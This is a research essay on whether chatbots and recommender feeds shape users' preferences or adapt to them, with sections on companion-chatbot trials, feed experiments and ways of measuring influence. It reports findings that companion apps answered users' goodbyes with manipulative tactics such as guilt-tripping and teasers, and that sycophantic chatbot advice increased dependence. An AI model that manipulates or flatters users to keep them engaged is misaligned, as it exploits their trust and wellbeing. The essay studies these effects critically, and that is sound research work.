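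Huang and colleagues found falling violation rates, so developers may have since changed direction. But Huang's tests and Kirk's measured different behaviors, so the results don't show whether current models are above or below 0.28.

### One extra case for every 23 people

Because an average can hide a minority who respond differently, Kirk and colleagues estimated two trends for each participant, one in how much they liked the chatbot and one in how sad they felt when the week's conversations ended.

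| Liking | Sadness at the end of the week | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% |
| Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Rose | Fell | 13.8% |

The researchers interpret falling liking combined with rising sadness as a sign of developing dependency. This pattern was more common with the warmer versions. There was one extra case for every 23 people who used a warmer version instead of a colder one, a difference in risk of about 4.3 percentage points. When the researchers compared people who discussed personal matters with a warmer version and people who debated policy with a colder one, the difference was one extra case for every 11 people, or about 9 points.

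The difference between randomized groups is more informative than the 23% itself. The classification uses only the direction of each trend, so a person whose liking fell by a fraction of a point is grouped with someone who became very bored. Sadness also rose in every condition in the final week, so many people would have shown an upward trend whichever chatbot they had. Both problems would affect all versions alike, so neither easily explains why the pattern was more common with the warmer versions.

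Epidemiologists call a figure such as 23 the "number needed to harm", though the harm here is a pattern in questionnaire answers. Nobody in this category received a diagnosis, and the trial did not find worse health among people who used the warmer versions.

### Staying longer without wanting more

A chatbot can also keep people talking when their preferences have not changed and they want to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when users say goodbye. In logs from three chatbots, users said goodbye in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations, and in more than half of the longest ones. A goodbye gives the app a clear signal that the user is about to leave.

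The researchers then tested six companion apps, including Replika, Character.ai and Chai. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and said goodbye. The companions used one of six manipulative tactics in reply to 37% of the 1,200 farewells. Some replies guilt-tripped the user for leaving so soon, and others hinted at a secret or offered a selfie. The audit used simulated users and short conversations, so the figure may not match what people encounter after months with a companion.

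The team tested the tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. Manipulative farewells increased what people did after saying goodbye, such as the number of messages they sent, by up to 14 times, compared with a low baseline because people normally do little at that point. Curiosity and anger explained the extra use, which suggests that some people stayed to object. Enjoyment did not explain it.

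This is good causal evidence that the tactics increased use, but not that people came to want the companion more. In a final experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app and to criticize it to others, especially when the companion sounded needy or coercive. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps have long sessions but lose many users over time. A farewell that increased minutes per session in an A/B test might therefore reduce the number of people still using the app three months later.

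A trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI also changed how long people talked. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, before the sycophantic update of April 2025. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and to set personal topics, set impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

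People spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the expressive one. Spoken exchanges may take longer than written ones, so it is fairer to compare the two voices. People spent about 11% more time with the expressive voice than with the neutral one. Letting people choose the topic also led to longer conversations than assigning one.

The extra minutes did not clearly make anyone more dependent. In the first version of the paper, people assigned to either voice ended up slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than text users, after the researchers adjusted for time spent. But the voices had increased the time spent, and adjusting for something the treatment changed can produce misleading differences. In a revised version, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The trial therefore provides evidence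 that design affects minutes of use, but no reliable evidence that the design changed what people wanted.

### Sycophancy and the intention to return

In the GPT-4o case, sycophancy arrived together with other changes, so nobody could tell whether it brought users back. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared the advice that sycophantic and non-sycophantic models gave participants about conflicts with other people. In two studies, participants who got the sycophantic advice rated it as better, trusted the model more and thought they were more likely to use it again.

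Those answers could occur without any shift in preferences, because people who already like being told they are right will prefer a sycophantic model. The answers are also about intentions, not actual return visits. But they suggest that sycophancy alone could be enough to win a test based on ratings or retention.

Sycophantic advice made participants less willing to take steps outside the conversation to repair the conflict. Myra Cheng and colleagues looked for a reason and found that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. They conclude that anyone may be susceptible, not only people who are vulnerable or unfamiliar with the technology.

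Someone who leaves a quarrel with a friend unresolved has one fewer person to talk to and perhaps more reason to go back to the chatbot that took their side, so they could eventually use it more. Researchers would have to follow people's friendships and chatbot use for months to find out whether this happens.

### Trials that found less loneliness

Many people turn to AI companions because they are lonely, and some experiments have found that companions help. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a research seminar summary from the Thai business school Sasin, describes earlier work by De Freitas and colleagues, who found that companions relieved loneliness about as much as interacting with a person did, and more than other technologies did. In a longer study, participants talked with a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. De Freitas and colleagues attribute the benefit to people feeling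 heard by the companion.

A later trial in Canada was less encouraging. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes how the university's researchers randomly divided 296 first-semester students into three groups. For two weeks, the students texted another student they didn't know, chatted with a supportive AI friend or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

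The journal group matters because almost any daily activity in a study might make people feel a little better. The Canadian trial also ran longer, and its participants had just moved to a place with many possible friends. A chatbot might still help someone who has nobody to text, at least for an evening. These trials measured loneliness, so they don't show whether the people who felt better also came to want more AI companionship. If they did, they might reasonably endorse that preference, because the companionship had helped them.

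In Kirk's trial, the warmer versions did not measurably improve psychosocial health. The researchers combined established questionnaires into one score for emotional health, including depression and anxiety, and another for social health, including loneliness. The estimated difference in emotional health between users of warmer and colder versions was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations. Any benefit to social health was also small at best. People felt slightly better right after talking to a warmer version, but this effect shrank over the month.

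People initially found personal conversations more engaging than policy debates, but the personal conversations led to slightly worse emotional health by the end. Compared with the single-session group, people who discussed personal matters were no worse off and people who debated policy were better off, so the personal conversations did not necessarily do harm. Kirk and colleagues suggest that they may have replaced something more beneficial, though this explanation again relies on comparing groups that the researchers had not randomized.

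### Heavy users and the direction of cause

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. Participants chose how far to exceed the five-minute daily minimum, so a bad month could have made someone both feel lonelier and spend more time with the chatbot. The team's preregistered questions were about the assigned voices and topics, according to a companion paper by Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*.

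On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialized less with other people. The trial had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues couldn't rule out other causes, such as the time of year. Most participants spent only about five minutes a day with the chatbot, far less than a devoted companion user might.

To study heavier use, researchers have turned to people who already have companions. Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users for *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026 as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*. Of these users, 244 also donated their chats, a total of 4,363 sessions averaging about 95 messages each. The chats were useful because people may not remember or admit how they use a companion.

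Users who had few social ties and sought emotional support from their companions reported lower well-being, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). Diyi Yang, whose laboratory the researchers worked in, goes further in an account from Stanford (2026), saying that many people feel lonelier when they engage with AI. The same association would also appear if isolated, unhappy people were the most likely to confide in a chatbot.

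Following the same people over time makes it easier to tell whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a year-long study of adults in four English-speaking countries. The results suggest that loneliness leads people to chatbots and that chatbot use then adds to their loneliness. More than 2,000 people took part and answered questions once a quarter, according to 404 Media, a technology news site. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a two-year study led by Aalto University in Finland. Companions gave comfort at first, but relying on them could later draw people away from human relationships.

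If loneliness and chatbot use do increase each other, a companion could, as a side effect, lead people to keep using it. They would return because the need that first brought them had grown, even if they had not developed a new taste for AI. Both long studies are observational, though, and something else, such as a divorce or an illness, could increase both loneliness and chatbot use.

### Neither attachment nor addiction, so far

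Researchers often describe results like these as attachment, dependence or addiction, but some psychologists think those terms are too strong. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. The reviewers examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that the evidence establishes neither true attachment nor a distinct behavioral addiction, though they accept that the bonds can mean a lot to people.

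In attachment theory, a person who is attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them for safety when distressed, uses them as a secure base from which to explore the world, and suffers when separated from them. Enjoying a chatbot's company or relying on it for reassurance does not meet that definition or the criteria for a behavioral addiction. One of the 12 studies surveyed students who used Replika and found that 90% were lonely and 90% felt at least moderate social support from the app, which shows companionship rather than attachment.

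Impram and colleagues lost the detailed records of their review's original search, so they rebuilt the set of studies by rechecking each source, and they don't claim that it is complete. Two of the 12 studies had not been peer reviewed. The researchers interpreted the studies individually rather than combining their results statistically. They show that the evidence they examined was insufficient, not that nobody becomes addicted. Another review, *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, similarly finds that existing evidence does not establish emotional dependency on companions as a clinical disorder.

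Other researchers are more willing to speak of addiction. PsyPost describes an analysis of 334 online posts and comments in which users reported symptoms that match criteria for behavioral addiction. Some said the chatbot dominated their thoughts at the expense of other activities, and others had tried to quit and failed. These accounts are a good reason to study such users clinically, but they can't show how common the problem is, because people who post about struggling with chatbots are not typical users and their posts aren't enough to diagnose them.

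Kirk's trial measured only part of what attachment theory means by attachment. It provides evidence mainly about distress at separation, the last of the four functions, and weaker evidence about wanting to stay close. It did not test whether people turned to the chatbot for safety when something went wrong, or whether having it made them more confident elsewhere.

A preference can shift without attachment or addiction. Researchers measured the 5.83-point difference in people's interest in future AI companionship by asking the same question before and after randomized use, so the result doesn't depend on how the bond is labeled.

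## How to tell whether the user or the system is steering

Kirk and colleagues fixed each chatbot's warmth before their trial, so only the user could change. In ordinary use, both the user and the system change. A feed adapts to what a person watches, the person gets used to what the feed offers, and after a few months the feed matches the person's taste. An outsider would see the same match whether the feed had adapted to that taste or created it.

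### Why watching is not enough

A small model shows the problem. Let *u* be the share of short clips, as opposed to longer videos, that a user would choose, and let *s* be the share the feed offers. At each step the user moves toward the feed at rate *a*, and the feed moves toward the user at rate *b*:

change in *u* = *a*(*s* − *u*)

change in *s* = *b*(*u* − *s*).

From starting points *u*₀ and *s*₀, they meet at

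(*bu*₀ + *as*₀)/(*a* + *b*).

If the user starts at 0 and the feed at 1, with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.3, they meet at 0.25, so the feed has moved three times as far as the user.

Now suppose short clips bring more engagement, so the company's tests keep pulling the feed toward 1. This adds *c*(1 − *s*) to the feed's change at each step. Both the user and the feed then end at 1, however weak the pull and whatever the values of *a* and *b*.

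A short observation would give the opposite impression. With *c* = 0.05, after ten steps the user has moved from 0 to 0.29 and the feed from 1 to 0.38, so the feed seems to be adapting to the user. But after 200 steps the user has reached 0.92, close to the feed's starting position of 1.

Users can have fixed aims too. Perhaps this one loves long documentaries, which keeps pulling them back toward 0 and adds −*du* to their change at each step. The user then settles at

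*ac*/(*ac* + *bd* + *cd*),

which is about 0.42 when *d* = 0.02. The feed settles at 0.50.

| Pull toward the company's target (*c*) | Pull toward the user's own aim (*d*) | User ends at | Feed ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

Fixed aims therefore matter more than speed of adaptation. If only one side has an aim, both sides end up at that aim, however fast each adapts. Speed affects the endpoint only when neither side has an aim or when both do. With both pulls, for example, doubling *b* to 0.6 would leave the user at 0.28.

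Under this model, one could also measure steering by changing one side's aim and seeing how far both endpoints move. Lowering the company's target by 0.2 would move the user's endpoint by 0.08, while raising the user's aim by 0.2 would move it by 0.12. Either change would move the feed's endpoint by 0.10. In this example the user has slightly more influence overall, although nobody could tell that from the endpoints alone.

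### Changing the feed for a random group

Researchers can measure a system's influence on people directly by changing the system for a randomly chosen group of users. Meta let academics do this during the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, instead of the usual algorithmic one.

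*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that during the three-month experiment, people with the chronological feed used Facebook and Instagram less and spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. On Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. Yet the researchers detected no change in people's political polarization, knowledge of the news or participation in politics. Two related experiments, which removed reshared posts or cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third, also found no measurable effect on polarization.

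The comparison group's feed also changed during the experiment. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm in that period to limit misinformation about the election. In a separate dataset, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% around that time. Some of the difference between the two feeds may therefore reflect these emergency changes rather than the normal algorithm.

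Switching an algorithm off also misses any earlier effects that persist. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) avoided this limit by testing the effects of switching it on as well as off. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so the researchers didn't need the company's help. They randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About three-quarters of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand.

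Switching the algorithm on increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12. Switching it off moved opinions by 0.02, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither change affected which party people supported or how hostile they felt toward the other side.

A change in whom people followed may explain the asymmetry. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists, and people who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative ones. People who switched it off kept the accounts they already followed. In terms of the model, the algorithm seems to have moved the user's anchor, so switching it off didn't return the user to their earlier position.

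This is not a full reversal test, because nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again. The people who could switch it on had previously chosen to avoid it, so they may respond differently from other people. Gauthier and colleagues found that the results held after adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits, but they acknowledge that an unrecorded trait, such as a desire for control, could still matter.

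Outsiders can also alter a feed with a browser extension that reorders posts before the user sees them. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, did this for ten days with 1,256 users of X. They used a language model to find posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended the method to 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. They randomly assigned people to the normal ranking or one of five alternatives, such as promoting constructive posts or adding reliable news. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. In Piccardi's experiment the effect was 2.1 points.

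The alternatives reduced active use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but increased it by 0.32 on X. So a ranking that makes people slightly less hostile doesn't necessarily reduce engagement. But this kind of extension doesn't work in phone apps. It also changes what the feed shows but not what the company trains its system to achieve, so it can't measure the effect of training for a different target.

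All these experiments measure the system's influence on users. To measure influence in the other direction, researchers have to vary the user's behavior and watch how the system responds, as Kaplan and colleagues did with their copied TikTok accounts.

### What to compare the user with

An experiment measures a feed's influence relative to what the comparison group gets. Suppose betting videos rise from 20% to 50% of what a person using the feed would choose, and from 20% to 40% for similar people without it. The feed then accounts for 10 points of the 30-point rise.

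Users' preferences can also shift naturally in the opposite direction from the shift a recommender causes. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, simulated users with a random feed drifted in the opposite direction from those whose recommenders maximized engagement. Comparing users only with their starting preferences would have missed part of the recommenders' influence.

On a real platform, a chronological feed is the easiest baseline to obtain, but the algorithm still influences it. In Gauthier's experiment, people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm had about 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds, because they had followed different people. Iyer notes that users with chronological feeds also see posts by friends whose own feeds are algorithmic.

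A random feed avoids the first problem, but few people would put up with one for months, and those who did would be unusual. Taking the product away removes people's messages from friends and much of their news along with the algorithm. Each baseline therefore answers a different question, and a result that holds across several is more convincing.

Researchers can't check Carroll and colleagues' model-based estimates of the baseline against real people's hidden preferences, but they can check whether the model predicts what people choose. In the simulation, wrong assumptions about how people choose made these predictions worse, so poor predictions would at least be a sign that the assumptions may be wrong.

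### Taking the product away

If a product is holding a preference in place, the preference should shift back when the product is removed. In the two-variable model, a user who leaves the feed drifts back toward their own aim at rate *d*. Starting from 0.42, with *d* = 0.02, they need about 34 steps to get halfway. After ten steps they are still at 0.34, so a slow recovery could look like a permanent change in a short experiment. A user with no aim of their own would stay where the feed had left them.

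*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) describes a 2020 experiment in partial withdrawal with about 2,000 American adults. A phone app recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, a randomly chosen group earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their daily use.

While the payments lasted, that group used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the comparison group. Most of the reduction disappeared when the payments stopped, with the difference falling to 19 minutes a day in the next three weeks and 12 in the three weeks after that.

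The lasting difference is good evidence that using these apps causes people to use them more later. This side effect can keep people using a product even if the company didn't plan it. But the experiment can't show that ranking algorithms are responsible, because it treated the six apps together and one of them was a web browser. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) also note in *Digital addiction* that a habit could reflect learning or investment that benefits the user.

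Complete withdrawal has larger effects, but they are harder to interpret. In another part of the 2020 project, some of about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users deactivated their accounts for six weeks before the election. Their reported votes shifted away from Donald Trump, although the effect did not reach the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Deactivating Facebook in a 2018 study reduced polarization.

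Gauthier and colleagues suggest that deactivating an account can change opinions when switching off the algorithm doesn't, because deactivation also cuts people off from the accounts they follow. If so, withdrawal tests the whole environment that the user and the platform have built together. It is therefore a good way to tell whether a preference depends on the product, but not whether the user or the system produced it.

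### Asking what people endorse

People can also show what they approve of by restricting themselves in advance. Allcott and colleagues gave another random group a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. New limits took effect the next day, and in most cases users couldn't override them immediately. Nobody had to use the tool, but 78% of the group set limits that constrained them and kept doing so into the final weeks. The whole group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. People were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

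The researchers then estimated how much people would use the apps if they had no self-control problems and stuck to their plans. The direct effect was the 22 minutes, but using an app less also weakens the habit, which reduces use further. The model predicts a long-run drop of 48 minutes a day, or 31%. This is roughly the result if each minute cut from a person's usual daily use lowers demand by another 0.54 minutes, since 22/(1 − 0.54) is about 48.

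Individual users differ widely from the average. Allcott and colleagues (2026) estimate that self-control problems add less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They estimate that this overuse costs American social media users about $20 billion a year. But a single platform may be worth between $50 billion and $300 billion a year to those users, who can overuse it and still be glad to have it.

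Knowing how a product will affect them also isn't enough to put users in control of it. Participants due to receive the payments correctly predicted that they would use the apps less afterward. They could have made the paid weeks easier by cutting down beforehand, but they cut down only about 12% as much as the model predicts for someone who takes habits fully into account.

These figures come from volunteers early in the pandemic, before short-video feeds had spread across most platforms. The surveys also guided people toward limits that matched their ideal use, and the researchers think the tool alone would have achieved less. More importantly, the 31% is a gap between plans and behavior that any enjoyable app might produce. In March 2026, Meta and Google were found liable in a US case, *K.G.M. v. Meta*, for deliberately designing addictive platforms. To measure how much of the gap comes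 from design, researchers would have to offer the same time limits to people using different versions of an app.

A second approach compares what people engage with to what they say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each of 806 Twitter users, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten newest from accounts the person followed. Participants rated the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

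The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than those in a chronological feed (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the algorithmic feed, but readers in the study did not prefer the political tweets it chose. The researchers also built a third set from the tweets people said they valued most. It was less angry and less partisan, though it may also have contained more posts that agreed with the reader.

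This result is evidence against the worry that years of angry tweets had made people want angry tweets, since they would presumably have said so. The algorithm seems to have exploited reactions that people didn't endorse. A narrower gap would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that the feed had learned people's preferences or that it had shaped them.

These participants said what they wanted without first learning how their tastes had formed, so their quick ratings are not fully endorsed preferences either.

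### Looking for influence in the timing

When nobody can run an experiment, researchers can look at which side changes first. The economist Clive Granger proposed the standard test in 1969. Applied to a feed, it begins by predicting a person's behavior from their own past behavior, then adds what the feed showed them earlier. If the prediction improves, the feed "Granger-causes" the behavior. A common measure of the improvement is

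ln(error variance without the feed / error variance with the feed).

If adding the feed's history cuts the error variance from 1 to 0.8, the measure is 0.22. The researcher then repeats the calculation in the other direction and compares the two values.

Transfer entropy, which the physicist Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000, uses the same idea but doesn't assume that the relationship follows a straight line. In its simplest form, the flow from system to user is

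*H*(*u*ₜ₊₁ | *u*ₜ) − *H*(*u*ₜ₊₁ | *u*ₜ, *s*ₜ),

where *H* is the remaining uncertainty, in bits, about what the user will do next. The first term assumes that the researcher knows only the user's last action, and the second that they also know what the system last did.

Both measures fail when something else influences the user and the system at different speeds. Suppose each day has a 50% chance of a big football match. On match days the feed immediately shows football, because millions of other people are watching it. One user ignores those videos, hears about the match from colleagues the next day and then searches for the highlights. The transfer entropy from feed to user is one bit a day, the maximum for a yes-or-no choice, and the transfer entropy from user to feed is zero. By this measure the feed completely controls whether the user searches, although it has no effect on the user.

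Recommenders make this error especially likely because they are built to predict what people will want. A good one shows football before the user asks for it, whether or not showing it influences what the user wants.

It is just as easy to miss influence that exists. If a feed offers exactly the same mix every day, its history can't improve any prediction, so the measured flow is zero even if that mix has shaped everything the person likes. In the two-variable model, the flow also falls to zero once the user and the feed have both settled at the company's target.

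The debate about YouTube shows that existing demand can be mistaken for a system's influence. Studies found that viewers often reached extreme political videos through links on other sites or through channels they already subscribed to. Before those studies, as Milli and colleagues recount, many people suspected that YouTube's recommendations led viewers to such videos. Pedreschi and colleagues value observational studies for covering large populations but say that causal claims need further evidence. A company could supply some of that evidence by choosing a small share of recommendations at random, since outside events can't explain the effects of a random choice.

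### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose measuring how far a company could move its users if it tried. Let *z*(*u*) be what user *u* does now, such as the minutes they spend on a type of video, and let *z*_f(*u*) be what they would do if the company took action *f*, such as changing its algorithm. Performative power is

*P* = max over *f* of the average of E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*_f(*u*))],

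where dist is the distance between the two outcomes, E is the expected value and the average covers all users. (Strictly, it is the supremum, the smallest upper limit, in case no single action reaches the maximum.)

Suppose three people watch 20, 30 and 40 minutes of political videos a day, and a new algorithm would change this to 25, 30 and 20. The individual changes are 5, 0 and 20 minutes, so the average distance is about 8.3. An A/B test would show only a 5-minute fall in average viewing, because increases and decreases partly cancel. The size of this result can't exceed the average distance for the same algorithm change, which in turn can't exceed *P*, so any well-run feed experiment gives a minimum value for the company's power.

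By this reasoning, Stray's experiment implies that X can change active use by at least 0.32 minutes per user per day, at least among people like the participants. Gauthier's implies that, for at least 3.7% of users previously on the chronological feed, switching on X's algorithm changes whether they follow any conservative account. The company's actual power could be much greater than these low minimums, because Stray's figure is an average over five rankings and neither team was looking for the change with the largest effect. *Performative Prediction* (2023) adds that the measure applies both to changes that have already happened and to ones a company might make.

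Hardt and colleagues use performative power to separate learning from steering. A company learns when it fits its system to people as they are, and steers when it chooses a system for the behavior it will produce. The researchers prove that performative power limits how much a company can gain by steering instead of learning, so a company with little of this power can gain little from steering. They count choosing a model by A/B test as steering. A company that selects versions for retention is therefore choosing between the users each version would produce, even if its engineers don't think of it that way.

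In one theoretical model of a market, personalization increases a monopolist's power, while good alternatives reduce it. Two companies offering perfect substitutes could have no power. The model may not fit companion chatbots well, because months of shared history make a rival a poor substitute.

Performative power doesn't measure whether a change is good for people or how long it lasts. An app that helps people stop gambling could score as highly as one that encourages it. The score also covers only the system's power over users. To compare that with users' power over the system, researchers would need to measure both on the same scale.

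### A combined protocol for a chatbot

No single test covers influence in both directions, lasting effects and endorsement, but one trial could combine tests of all three. It would randomize the aims of both the user and the system, because these aims appear to matter most in the two-variable model.

The researchers would need two versions of a chatbot that keep adapting to each user. One would adapt to increase return visits, and the other to what users say, a week after a conversation, about whether it helped them. Half the people with each version would first write down what they want from the chatbot and set limits on their use, with the kind of guidance Allcott and colleagues provided. The rest would receive only the chatbot. A fifth group would get no chatbot, a comparison that Kirk and colleagues' trial lacked. Those with a chatbot would decide when to use it and would not be paid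 for using it.

Every two weeks, each participant would choose from the same list of ways to spend half an hour, such as phoning a friend, reading, going for a walk or talking to a chatbot. The researchers would arrange for one choice to happen, so that answers had consequences. The share of choices for the chatbot would measure preference separately from the effects of the app's notifications and design.

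To see how the chatbot had changed, the researchers would copy each account, with its memory, and send the copy a fixed set of messages. These might include a goodbye, a question with a short, complete answer, and a plan to spend less time online. The researchers would then measure how often the chatbot tried to prolong its use. Session length would be a poor substitute because, as Shirali points out, a student may benefit from a long conversation while an engineer just wants a quick answer.

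After three months, a random half of the chatbot users would lose access for another three months. At the end, the researchers would explain the design and the results so far, then ask people whether they approved of how their choices had changed.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Choices from the list depend on the chatbot's aim but hardly on the user's | The system has more influence on what people want |
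| Both the list choices and the copied chatbots' behavior depend mainly on the user's aim | The user is steering |
| Every chatbot group changes equally compared with the group that had none | Having the product changes preferences, whatever its aim |
| The difference fades after people lose access | The product was maintaining the preference |
| The difference lasts, and people disapprove of it once they know its origin | The system has changed people in its own favor against their judgment |

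If 18% of choices went to the chatbot under one aim and 26% under the other, detecting the difference would take about 420 people per aim, according to the sample-size formula for an A/B test and counting one choice from each person. Detecting a fall from 26% to 22% after withdrawal would take about 1,800 people in each group. Testing for reversal therefore requires many more people than testing for a shift, which may be one reason such tests are rare. Dropout further increases the number of people a study must recruit. In Stray's experiment, 17,095 people installed the extension, but the final survey received only 3,739 responses.

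The comparison would still depend on how strongly the researchers changed each side's aim. Thoroughly retraining the chatbot could easily have a larger effect than a ten-minute goal-setting exercise. To address this, the researchers could use changes of a size that occurs in practice, such as the difference between two versions a company has released and the controls it already offers. The trial would also need rules for stopping early, because it would expose people to a product that the researchers suspect harms some of them.

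### What outsiders would need

An independent team could build a small version of this trial with an open-weight model, but it would need the company's records to find out what a commercial product does. Pedreschi and colleagues ask for such records from recommender systems. For a chatbot, the equivalent would include the version that produced each reply, its private instructions and the contents of its memory at the time.

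A dated log of changes is just as important. Bagchi and colleagues note that scientists register their experiments in advance, but platforms don't register changes to their algorithms. The public still doesn't know exactly when most of Facebook's 63 emergency changes took effect or what each one did. A company that knew it was being studied could improve its algorithm just for the study.

Researchers currently have to choose between access to a platform and independence from it. Meta's cooperation made very large experiments possible, but Michael Wagner, the academic who monitored the project, concluded that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers", though he also called the studies rigorous. Gauthier and colleagues worked without X's cooperation, but had to rely on most participants' own reports of which feed they had used.

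Access to platform data has become worse in some respects. By 2024, X and Reddit had reduced what outsiders could see, and Facebook hadn't updated an important dataset on shared links since 2022. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the EU's Digital Services Act could help if regulators enforce it properly. The most useful records for telling who is steering might be those of long-term holdout groups, which are users a company keeps on an old version for months to measure the combined effect of its changes.

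### Whether any preference is untouched

All these tests compare people with how they would have been otherwise. One objection is that there is no original preference to recover. Kanwal and Tran draw on decades of research suggesting that people construct many preferences while choosing, instead of looking them up in memory. After a difficult choice, people often come to value the chosen option more. They favor a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate but not the equivalent death rate. Their preferences can also change depending on whether researchers ask them to choose, rate or price the options. A survey about chatbots may therefore create some of the preferences it reports.

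Carroll and colleagues share part of this doubt. They acknowledge that their method treats a preference as whatever explains a person's choices at a given moment, which leaves out longer-term preferences and may assume that people's preferences are more stable than they are.

Researchers can measure a chatbot's effect on people's preferences even though advertising, parents and friends have already influenced those preferences. If they randomly divide people into two groups and only one uses the chatbot, a later difference between the groups is an effect of the chatbot. Drug trials can likewise include patients whom earlier treatments have affected. Asking people about their preferences may change their answers, but most of that effect cancels out if both groups get the same questions. Researchers can check for the rest by measuring preferences in more than one way and by waiting until the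 end to question some people.

The objection is stronger when everyone already uses the product. People in the comparison group then have friends whose habits the product has changed, so a trial that randomizes individuals will miss part of the product's influence. Randomizing whole schools or towns would capture more of that influence, but nobody can randomize a whole society.

No single baseline is clearly the right one for judging whether the user or the system is steering. A random feed, a chronological feed and no feed at all would each lead people to want somewhat different things, and none of these is what the person "really" wants. Researchers can measure how much a user's preferences differ from those under each baseline, but which difference matters depends on values.

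Asking people what they endorse doesn't fully solve this problem, because a product that changes preferences may also change the standards people use to judge them. A trial could partly check for this by asking each group to judge the other's preferences as well as its own. If both groups knew how the preferences arose and thought the chatbot users had come to rely on it too much, the verdict wouldn't depend on which group a person had been in. If each group approved only of its own preferences, the trial would show that the chatbot changed people but not whether it changed them for the worse.
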